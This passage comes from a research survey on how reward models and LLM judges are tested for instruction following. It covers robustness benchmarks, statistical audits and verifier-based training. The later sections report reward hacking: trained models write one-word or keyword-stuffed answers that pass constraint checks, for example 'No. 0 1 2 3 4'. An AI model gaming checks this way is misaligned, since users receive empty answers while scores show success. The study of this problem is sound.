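Tests of the second kind change the wording or formatting of the responses but not whether they comply with the instruction. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 changes to pairs from RewardBench. Some are trivial, such as extra spaces around punctuation or ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate natural variation with typos, paraphrases or repeated translation into Spanish and back.

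One of their examples involves a constraint. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark", while the rejected one lists sharks, whales and dolphins. After paraphrasing, one response still names two animals and the other still names three, so the ranking should stay the same. Wu and colleagues test the ranking instead of the individual scores because a change like the quotation marks may make both responses a little worse.

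The ten leading reward models tested consistently lost accuracy when the inputs were changed, in some cases falling below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the answer format, either a box or a heading, reveals which solution is correct. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to as little as 73%. Format therefore affects trained rewards, but it can't be the only influence, because a model that relied on format alone would have got nearly every swapped pair wrong.

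Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. The table compares its accuracy with that of a standard model, before and after the changes.

| RewardBench category | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
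| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The training roughly halved the drop in accuracy in the two chat categories, and it helped with kinds of change that the model had not seen in training. But the drop shrank partly because the model was less accurate to start with. On safety, the trained model did worse than the standard model both before and after the changes.

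Paraphrase training also poses a risk for instruction following, because a reward model trained to treat a required phrase and its paraphrase alike would lose the ability to enforce exact wording. For example, "The details are where the devil hides" is a fair paraphrase of the required ending, but it breaks the constraint. Anyone using this method for constraints should run a verifier on each paraphrase and keep only those that leave compliance unchanged.

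#### Is the drop more than chance?

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, add a statistical test. For each pair, they take $\sigma$ of the margin, which is the probability that the reward model assigns to the correct choice, before and after a change. They then test whether this probability falls on average.

Suppose it falls by 10, 8, 5 and 4 percentage points in four pairs and rises by 2 in a fifth, for an average fall of 5 points. If the change had no systematic effect, each of the five differences could just as easily have had the opposite sign. There are 32 combinations of signs, and two give an average fall of at least 5 points, so the probability of a fall this large by chance (the p-value) is 2/32, or about 0.06. With hundreds of pairs there are too many combinations to list, so Zang and colleagues sample $B$ of them at random. If $c$ of these give a fall at least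 as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

They also report an effect size, which is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In the example it is 1.09, which is large, but five pairs are too few for it to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. With thousands of pairs, even a tiny effect can be significant.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on ten changes, five to the prompt and five to the responses, for a total of 260 tests on one set of prompts. At a 5% threshold, about 13 tests would look significant even if no model had any weakness, so the researchers adjusted the thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms.

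In their results table, 22 of the 26 models show a significant fall on the chat prompts, although the text gives the number that fail as 21. Translating the responses lowered confidence in all 22, and replacing words with synonyms did so in 20. Lengthening the responses had a significant effect on only four models, and adding spaces around the prompt's punctuation had a significant effect on three.

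The translation result is weak evidence of a flaw in the reward models. Someone who writes in English and receives two answers in another language has reason to be unhappy with both, so a reward model may reasonably be less sure which is better. Expanding a response can also change its content, for example by fixing the mistake that made it the worse of the two.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether their measure predicts problems in training. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, and used each to train one language model on ordinary data and another on perturbed data. The higher the measured risk, the worse the model trained on perturbed data did compared with the one trained on ordinary data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely, and GPT-5 judged general answer quality, not instruction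 compliance.

None of the ten changes alters what the prompt asks for, but the same statistical test also works for sets of two instructions and two responses. We calculate $G$ for many sets and flip the signs at random. A $G$ of 0.05 in a single set could easily be noise. An average of 0.05 over 500 sets might well be significant, and would then show that the instruction has some effect on the reward, but it would still be far too small to outweigh an $F$ of 0.35.

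#### Squared margins on ties

To summarise how unequally a reward scores tied responses, Moya and colleagues use the mean squared margin on a set of $n$ ties kept out of training:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^2$$

Here $m_i$ is the score of one response in tie $i$ minus the score of the other. The order of the two responses is arbitrary, so squaring keeps positive and negative margins from cancelling. For example, margins of 2, −2, 1 and −1 average zero, the ideal value, but their mean square is 2.5. A typical margin is then about 1.6, which gives one of two equally good responses an 83% chance of being preferred.

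The measure has a practical advantage over testing one feature at a time, because nobody has to specify which irrelevant difference the reward responds to. But it detects only differences that occur in the ties. For example, if the ties differ only in length, the measure will miss a preference for bold type.

$E$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score multiplies $E$ by four without changing any ranking, so comparing $E$ across reward models can mislead. Dividing $E$ by the mean squared margin on pairs where one response breaks a constraint corrects for this. If that mean is 10, the ratio in the example is 0.25, and irrelevant differences typically move the score half as much as a broken constraint does. The comparison with broken constraints is also needed because a reward model that gives every response the same score has an $E$ of zero, even though it can't detect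 broken constraints.

Ties are rarely exact, and any real difference in quality between the two responses adds to $E$. Moya and colleagues leave open the problem of how to construct reliable ties for ordinary data.

### Rewrites that change too much

Most of these tests use a language model to rewrite responses, and the model may change more than it was told to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this can distort the results and proposes a correction.

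The researchers measured whether starting with a vowel changes the reward a model gives a film review. They chose this case because they knew the vowel should have no effect. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review, changing only whether it started with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the reward by 2 points, but the typos caused the difference.

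To correct this, GPT-4o changes the rewritten review back so that it starts with a vowel again, and the researchers compare the two rewritten versions instead of using the original. Both versions have clean spelling, and in this example both scored −5.6, which gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole experiment, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from single rewriting moved further from zero as they added more.

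Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions:

- The unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds a vowel as when it removes one.
- The unintended changes add the same amount to the reward whether or not the response has the feature being tested.

They then applied the method to several leading reward models. Length appeared to have a much larger effect when they compared the average scores of long and short responses than when they used double rewriting. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages, because longer responses in the data also differ in other ways. They also found that a reward model built to reduce length bias had improved less than it appeared to when they compared averages, and that it may have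 started to penalise complexity.

"Mainly an artefact" may be an overstatement. A rewriter told to lengthen a text can add information or padding, and a reward model could respond to these in opposite ways. The average effect can also be near zero even if the model prefers long answers on some prompts and short ones on others.

#### Breaking one constraint

The first assumption is doubtful when the feature is compliance itself. A language model told to spoil an ending may write worse prose throughout, and one told to repair an ending may polish the whole story. The unintended changes then depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel, and the estimated effect of the ending includes an effect of the prose.

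If a program can check a constraint, a program can often also edit the response to violate it. For example, it can replace a required sentence with another of the same length and leave every other word unchanged. A verifier can then confirm that the edited response violates this constraint and still meets the others.

Even a precise edit may remove something of value. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly four bullet points, and deleting one lowers the score by 0.9. The drop could reflect the broken constraint or the lost information. To separate the two, we can make the same deletion under a prompt that asks for exactly three. The shorter list now complies, so its score should rise. If it falls by 0.3 instead, then $F$, the preference for the longer list whatever the prompt, is 0.6, and $G$, the effect of the instruction, is 0.3. The instruction does affect this reward, but the list of four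 still scores higher when the user asks for three.

### Signals inside the reward model

All the tests so far need edited prompts or responses. Another approach uses the reward model's internal representation to try to detect when a language model has begun to exploit the reward during reinforcement learning.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck. InfoRM compresses each prompt and response into a short list of numbers before computing the reward. Its training objective favours information that helps predict the preference label and penalises everything else.

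Miao and colleagues then use the Mahalanobis distance to compare responses written during reinforcement learning with responses from the model before that stage. This distance measures how far a response lies from the average of the earlier responses, relative to their usual spread in each direction. If one of the numbers normally varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 is unremarkable in the first but five times the usual spread in the second. Responses beyond a threshold count as outliers, and they use the share of outliers to decide when to stop training. With a threshold set at the 1% level, about 1% of responses would be outliers even if nothing had changed.

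In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward lay much further out than normal ones. GPT-4 had identified these responses by looking for common patterns of exploitation, so the result may not extend to patterns that GPT-4 would miss. The separation appeared in InfoRM's compressed representation but not in a standard reward model's representation, so a developer can't simply add the measure to an existing reward model.

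The larger difficulty for instruction following is that the distance measures how unusual a response is rather than whether it complies. A story that misses its required ending can look like the stories the model wrote before. If a model has just learned to write in capitals on request, its compliant responses are new and could count as outliers.

The bottleneck doesn't guarantee a sound reward either. It keeps whatever helps predict the label, including length in a dataset where the chosen response is usually longer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a compliance failure in a model trained on mathematics with InfoRM as the reward model. The model began to write incomplete solutions that left out the required box around the final answer, and its measured accuracy collapsed.

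Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, likewise argue that general compression doesn't reliably remove a particular bias. Their alternative, DIR, targets a specific unwanted feature, such as length, format or sycophancy. During training, it penalises any information about how the two responses differ in that feature, including relationships that a simple correlation would miss.

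This targets the bias more directly, but it treats the feature as irrelevant to every prompt. If DIR removed all length information from a reward model's representation, the model could not distinguish a 250-word answer from a 400-word one when the user sets a limit of 300 words. Its $F$ for length would be close to zero, as intended, but so would its $G$.

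## Benchmarks that score reward models and judges on compliance

Editing prompts and responses is a good way to diagnose a single reward model. To compare many reward models and judges, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of responses with known labels. A model's score is usually the share of cases in which it prefers the compliant response.

That share means little unless we know how style and compliance are correlated in the benchmark. A judge that always prefers the more polished response, regardless of compliance, scores 90% if the compliant response is the more polished one in 90% of pairs. The same judge scores 50% if polish is unrelated to compliance, and 0% if the compliant response is always the plainer one.

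### Polished responses to the wrong instruction

In LLMBar, an early benchmark from 2023, Zeng and colleagues designed 319 of the 419 response pairs so that the more polished response fails to follow the instruction. For the largest group of these, they started with one instruction and found a similar but different one. The preferred response was a weak model's answer to the original instruction, and the rejected response was a stronger writer's answer to the similar one. For the rest of the 319, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction or an unhelpful response, or the researchers wrote the pair themselves. They discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the others by hand.

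GPT-4 chose the compliant response in 73.1% of these adversarial pairs with a basic prompt and 82.8% with the best one, while human experts agreed on 95% of a sample. Adding rules to the prompt, such as giving priority to whether a response carries out the instruction, raised accuracy to 80.8%. Also asking GPT-4 to reason before answering lowered it to 76.6%, because GPT-4 often favoured the polished response even more when it reasoned.

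Three reward models of the time scored between 31% and 38% on the adversarial pairs, well below chance, so they systematically preferred the wrong response. They scored 64% to 70% on the 100 pairs without adversarial filtering. The filtering probably explains part of the low scores, since pairs that mislead ChatGPT are likely to mislead other models with similar preferences. Both sets are needed because a judge that always picked the plainer response would do well on the adversarial pairs.

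Newer models have nearly closed the gap. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7%, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 88.1%. But a judge can spot most of LLMBar's bad responses by noticing that they do a different task, without checking any detailed constraint. RewardBench also includes these pairs, so developers have had a reason to tune their reward models to score well on them.

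### One answer in several styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies style and quality separately instead of setting them against each other in every pair. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

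A comparison counts as easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. A judge that always chose the more elaborate response would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. A judge that ignored style would do equally well on both, so the gap between a judge's easy and hard scores measures how much style affects its choices.

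In one of their examples, a reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Getting one crucial word wrong lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

In 2024, a leading reward model from the Skywork series got only 46.6% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons right. Its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2, gets 86.5% of the hard ones and 97.0% of the easy ones right, according to leaderboard figures in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Reward models have therefore become much less sensitive to length and formatting. But RM-Bench covers factual chat, code, mathematics and safety, with no category for constraints, so it does not test whether a reward model can enforce a request for plain text.

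### Constraints that a program can check

A benchmark can use a model's natural mistakes if a verifier can identify them. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took prompts from IFEval, sampled 32 responses to each from a single model and labelled them with IFEval's checks. They dropped most prompts on which nearly all the responses passed or nearly all failed, then paired passing responses with failing ones. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, so a reward model or judge can't use differences between writers to tell which one passed.

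Always picking the longer response was right in 52% of these pairs, so length was almost useless for telling which response was better. The reward models and judges of 2024 chose correctly in only 54% to 64% of them. Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model overall, scored 79% on mathematics pairs built in the same way but 62% on the IFEval pairs.

The Precise IF (instruction following) part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 160 prompts from real users, each with an added constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". Each prompt has one response that meets the constraint and three that don't, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not spoiled the response in other ways.

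Another part of the benchmark, Focus, follows LLMBar's approach and tests whether a model can pick the one on-topic response among four. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 98% on Focus but 66% on Precise IF. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, another reward model, scores 95% and 37%. Both models are much better at recognising whether a response addresses the request than at checking an added constraint.

The best Precise IF scores have since risen. Wen and colleagues measured 71.3% for GPT-5 mini and 79.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. They describe RewardBench 2 as approaching saturation, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists it as unsaturated, which seems to describe Precise IF better.

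RewardBench 2 also tests ties, where a prompt has several equally good answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among right ones. Suppose "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.4 and "brown" 2.0. The ranking is correct, but the gap between red and green (0.6) is larger than the gap between green and brown (0.4). Training on this reward would push the model from green to red more strongly than from brown to green.

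### Ranking several responses at once

Most of these benchmarks only require the reward model or judge to pick the best response, and they use constraints that a program can check. IF-RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues released in March 2026, has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each, including constraints on style and on the situation a response should suit. Some constraints appear in earlier turns of a conversation or in a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

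The benchmark contains 6,011 responses from 16 models, but all responses to a given instruction come from the same model. People labelled whether each response met each constraint, except for constraints that a reliable program could already check. The benchmark records a preference between two responses only if one is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one.

Suppose an instruction asks for a story with a fixed last sentence, under 300 words, told in the first person:

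| Response | Right ending | Under 300 words | First person |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q | Yes | Yes | No |
| R | Yes | No | No |
| S | No | Yes | Yes |

P beats the other three, and Q beats R. The rule gives no preference between Q and S because each meets a constraint that the other misses. It also gives none between S and R, even though S meets two constraints and R only one. Ranking S above R would assume that the word limit and the point of view together matter more than the ending.

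Annotators then removed unclear preferences, for example where both responses broke a constraint but the losing one broke it less badly, or where the responses differed a lot in style. They kept 71.2% of the preferences, or 9,145. The preferred response is the longer one in 49% of them, so length isn't useful for predicting which response is preferred.

To compare a judge's ranking with these preferences, Wen and colleagues use Kendall's correlation, $\tau_b$. Let $C$ be the number of preferences that the judge ranks correctly, $D$ the number it reverses and $T$ the number for which it gives both responses the same score. Since every recorded preference has a winner,

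$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D)(C+D+T)}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random scores average about 0. In the example, a judge that gives 3 points to P, 2 each to Q and R, and 1 to S gets three of the four preferences right and ties the other, so $\tau_b = 3/\sqrt{3 \times 4} \approx 0.87$. If it ranked R above Q instead of tying them, $\tau_b$ would be $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$.

The table shows average results for two ways of judging. In the first, the judge uses a checklist to decide whether the response meets each constraint, then scores the response by the share met. In the second, the judge compares whole responses without a checklist, or a reward model scores them. F1, explained below, measures how well a judge identifies met and broken constraints.

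| Judge | F1, met | F1, broken | $\tau_b$, each constraint | $\tau_b$, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
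| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | – | – | – | 0.133 |

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.755 would mean ranking 88% of preferences correctly, 0.609 would mean 80% and 0.133 would mean 57%. Skywork-Reward-V2 was the best of the dedicated reward models, all of which averaged below 0.2. The strongest judges in the table are about a year old, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap with humans.

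Some of the low scores come from conflicts between system and user prompts. About a fifth of the instructions with system prompts come from a dataset in which the system prompt often contradicts the user and should take priority. On these instructions, most judges preferred the response that obeyed the user, and DeepSeek-V3.2's correlation was −0.47. These judges prioritised the wrong prompt rather than overlooking a constraint.

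### Why judges miss violations

F1 combines two kinds of error. For broken constraints, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{violations found}}{2 \times \text{violations found} + \text{violations missed} + \text{false alarms}}$$

Every judge in the table has a lower F1 for broken constraints than for met ones, and so do humans. This is partly because broken constraints are less common, since responses met 74.6% of the constraints. A judge that was wrong 10% of the time on both would have an F1 of 0.93 for met constraints and 0.82 for broken ones.

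The observed gap is larger than that. If we treat the published averages as coming from one pool of constraints, Gemini 3 Pro missed about 40% of violations but raised false alarms on about 5% of met constraints. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed about 63% and raised false alarms on 4%, while humans missed about 32% and raised false alarms on 5%. These rates are rough because Wen and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each instruction before averaging.

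One likely reason judges are lenient is that a lenient guess is usually right. If three quarters of constraints are met, an uncertain judge is right more often when it answers "met". "Broken" is the better guess only if the evidence is more than three times as likely when a constraint is broken as when it is met.

Many constraints also apply to the whole text. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to write two sentences without the letter "e". The response reads "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The first sentence complies, but "near", "lone" and "tree" in the second do not. A judge has to check every word to confirm compliance, and if it skips one of the offending words, it is more likely to pass the response.

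Lee and colleagues' benchmark labels 653 constraints as met, partly met or broken. Of these, 555 are met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 85% accurate without finding any violations. They therefore also report an F1 score averaged over the three labels. They tested newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that judges that performed well overall did not always reliably detect the rarer partly met or broken constraints.

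*SEQUOR* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with all four judges finding violations easier to detect than compliance. The responses came from models asked to write one response that satisfied a constraint and another that violated it. A model told to break a constraint probably breaks it blatantly, whereas one that is trying to comply tends to produce near misses. Compliant and non-compliant responses were also equally common, so lenient judges had no advantage. Preference data made from a model's own failures probably resemble IF-RewardBench more closely than SEQUOR.

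### What scoring each constraint gains

Wen and colleagues found that judging each constraint separately gave a better ranking than comparing whole responses. Correlation improved by 0.06 for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.15 for GLM-4.6 and 0.18 for Llama-3.3-70B.

On single-turn instructions, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better when it compared whole responses than when it used a checklist (0.589 against 0.561), and so did DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.397 against 0.359). Checklists raised their average scores because they helped on instructions with earlier turns or system prompts. For these judges, a checklist may help mainly by gathering scattered constraints in one place. People had corrected the checklists, so automatically generated ones might help less.

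Repeating the judgement also helped some judges. A majority vote over five attempts raised GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, but Qwen3-32B's rose only from 0.285 to 0.296. Turning off reasoning cut GLM-4.6's correlation to 0.284, whereas Zeng and colleagues saw reasoning harm GPT-4's performance in 2023.

### Training on checklists and rubrics

A judge that scores constraints separately can also supply the reward in training. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, train a classifier for this without human labels. They add constraints to an instruction one at a time, and label a response written after a constraint was added as meeting it and one written just before as breaking it. Some labels will be wrong, since a story can have a melancholy tone even when the instruction didn't ask for one.

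During reinforcement learning, the reward is the average score over all constraints, and programs score the constraints that have explicit rules. Across models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, training raised IFEval scores by between 2.6 and 21.6 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 73.8 to 83.0. For one 7-billion-parameter model, using only the classifier, without the programs, reduced the gain from 10.0 points to 5.8.

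The classifier receives the response and one constraint, but not the task, so a melancholy letter could earn the full reward for tone even if the user asked for a melancholy story.

Weng and colleagues use a broader rubric, a list of weighted criteria that GPT-5 writes from the prompt before training. A judge marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or missed (0), and the rubric score $s_r$ is the weighted average. The judge also gives the response an overall score $s_g$, and programs check explicit constraints to give a pass rate $s_c$. With equal weights, the reward is $(s_r+s_g+s_c)/3$.

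Suppose a rubric gives weight 3 to telling a story, 2 to the required ending and 1 to vivid detail. A charming story with the wrong ending and some vivid detail gets a rubric score of $(3+0+0.5)/6 = 0.58$. If its overall score is 0.9 and it fails the program's check, its reward is 0.49. A duller story with the right ending and equally vivid detail gets 0.92 from the rubric, 0.7 overall and 1 from the program, for a reward of 0.87. The overall score alone would have ranked the charming story higher.

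Training four models with this reward raised their IFEval scores by 2.1 to 12.1 points and their scores on the harder IFBench by 3.4 to 7.9 points.

#### Superficial checking

A judge can tick off a checklist without reading carefully. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the mistakes of leading judges on research and coding tasks and found two main problems. Judges marked criteria as fully met on fragmentary evidence, and they added requirements that the rubric did not contain, such as specific wording. If a judge accepts fragments, training on its scores can teach a model to supply only those fragments.

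Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different mistakes as judges. On average, two judges' errors overlapped by only 16% on the research tasks and 21% on the coding tasks. Combining several judges might therefore remove many errors that repeated votes from one judge would not.

Weng and colleagues' own ablation also found that a rubric alone did worse than a single overall score from the same judge, with 54.4% against 61.8% on Precise IF. Using both gave 68.3%, and adding programs gave 71.0%. Unlike IF-RewardBench's checklists, which contain only the instruction's constraints, Weng and colleagues' rubrics also cover general quality. This may reduce the weight given to the one constraint that separates the responses.

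### Does a high rank predict good results?

Best-of-N selection, in which a reward model or judge picks one of N responses, closely resembles a benchmark, so we would expect both to rank reward models and judges similarly. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt, using prompts from several evaluations. Average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with average results after selection, but the correlation was weaker for IFEval.

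To test compliance directly, Wen and colleagues collected 300 new instructions and sampled eight responses to each. Each of 15 judges picked a response, and the researchers measured the share of constraints it met. When the judges compared whole responses, IF-RewardBench ranked 96 of the 105 possible pairs of judges in the same order as this test, compared with 85 for LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 84 for Precise IF.

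The practical differences between judges were small. The best judge's picks met 85.7% of the constraints and the worst judge's met 79.6%, and many judges ranked next to each other differed by less than half a percentage point. The test also used the same response models and labelling procedure as IF-RewardBench, which probably favours that benchmark. Separate scoring lost its advantage in this test, as eight of the 12 judges tested with both methods picked better responses by comparing them whole.

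Training results are much harder to predict. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label preference pairs, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each set with DPO and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting models. Reward models that were more accurate on human preference data tended to produce more popular models. The correlation between accuracy on the IFEval pairs and the vote-based scores works out at only about 0.16. But the votes measured general appeal, so they can't show whether the models followed instructions better.

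Weng and colleagues compared rewards with the prompts, training settings and starting model all held fixed, and measured compliance afterwards:

| Reward | Precise IF accuracy | IFEval after training | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.2 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score | 61.8 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 54.4 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 68.3 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
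| Rubric, overall score and programs | 71.0 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 12 points higher than the rubric on Precise IF, but training on it lowered the IFEval score by 1.0, while training on the rubric raised that score by 7.6. Skywork-Reward-V2's effect on compliance was mixed, however, because it raised the IFBench score from 13.4 to 17.9. It also improved writing quality by 8.3 points. Among the four rewards based on the same judge, the two with the highest Precise IF scores also gave the best IFEval results.

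Skywork-Reward-V2 may have performed worse because it is based on Llama, and Weng and colleagues used it to train a Qwen model. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models and found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the trained model came from different lineages. When the lineages and training prompts matched, reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. A benchmark could therefore help rule out a poor reward model, but it was little help in choosing among decent ones.

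A benchmark also keeps its responses fixed, while training shifts a model towards whatever its reward overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A model trained with the off-the-shelf version of that judge had a rating of 542 at the same step, so which judge was better depended on when training stopped.

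## Models trained on automatically checked constraints

A model can be trained directly on the output of a verifier, such as one that checks a story's last sentence, to avoid rewarding irrelevant differences in plot and prose style. However, this verifier also passes a response that contains only the required sentence and no story, and several training runs have produced models that write such responses.

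### How a neutral check can favour short answers

In reinforcement learning on verifier rewards, the model writes responses during training and a program scores them. An early report on the method, *Tulu 3* (2024), found that using the verifier's reward alone worked better than adding a reward model's scores to it, which seemed to introduce noise.

Most of the work described here uses the GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) algorithm. The model writes several responses to each prompt. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

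Suppose a prompt asks the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The model writes six full explanations, three of which pass, and two one-word responses, which both pass. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average reward is 0.625. The one-word responses are each 0.375 above that average, while the full explanations are on average 0.125 below it. Training therefore pushes the model towards one-word responses, although the verifier has no rule about length.

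Brevity is an irrelevant feature here, but it predicts the reward because short texts have fewer chances to break the constraint. If each word has a 1% chance of breaking it, a 150-word answer passes 22% of the time and a 20-word answer 82%. Preference pairs labelled by a verifier can have the same bias. In reinforcement learning, the bias can also grow during training, because a model that has started to write short responses contributes more of them to later groups.

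### IFEval and IFBench as training targets

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had fitted their models too closely to its 25 types of constraint. They built IFBench from 58 new types. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on it. They also wrote 29 more types for training, called IFTrain, and used the verifiers for IFTrain's and IFEval's constraints to compute the reward.

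The method worked well on the constraints themselves. In a comparison on the same prompts, it scored 89.7% on IFEval, against 79.7% for DPO on pairs the verifiers selected, although the two scored nearly the same on IFBench. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through DPO.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
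| Verifiers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifiers and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Chat quality on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3, which suggests that the damage spreads to ordinary requests. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by about 2 points at most. In one example, the model had to solve a word problem about a flower shop and include several keywords in an answer of at least 972 words. It repeated the keywords in bold type and left the problem unsolved.

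To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. If a response earns any verifier reward, it gains 1 point when the reward model scores it above 7, and loses half a point otherwise. This recovered most of the lost chat quality, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. The combined run lasted 1,100 steps, against about 2,000 for a typical run, which may explain part of the difference. Adding a reward model also brings back any bias it has toward length or formatting.

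### Full credit without an answer

Yoon and colleagues found responses of this kind in leading models released in 2026. They gave each model requests from IFBench with and without the added constraint. Verifiers checked whether the responses satisfied the constraint, and three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request.

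DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantial explanation, which the judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The verifier gave this response full credit, but the judges rated it 2.00 on average. Anyone who looked only at the constraint score would count it as a success. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes widely used comparisons of models, measures instruction following using only the constraint score from IFBench.

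Among the leading models, those that satisfied constraints more often tended to give lower-quality responses. All the models that Yoon and colleagues compared with and without constraints did well on the requests alone, so weaker general ability doesn't explain the pattern. Adding the constraint lowered quality for all of them, and lowered it most for those with the highest constraint satisfaction. But these models come from different developers and differ in almost every respect, so the trend can't establish that verifier rewards caused the loss.

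The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developers release checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from several stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes these stages as supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning with DPO, then reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints, each with one from after DPO and one from after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later checkpoint met more constraints but answered the requests less well.

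The two checkpoints in each pair still differ in more than the constraint rewards, because the last stage also trained the models on other tasks. Comparing only two checkpoints can also miss what happens between them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studies a different behaviour in one of these models, notes that a tendency could rise early in reinforcement learning and fall before the end.

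#### Controlled training runs

Yoon and colleagues therefore trained models themselves, using about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. The models were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters. With verifier rewards alone, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with declines in all five cases. Comparing each model with itself before training gives much stronger evidence than the released checkpoints do.

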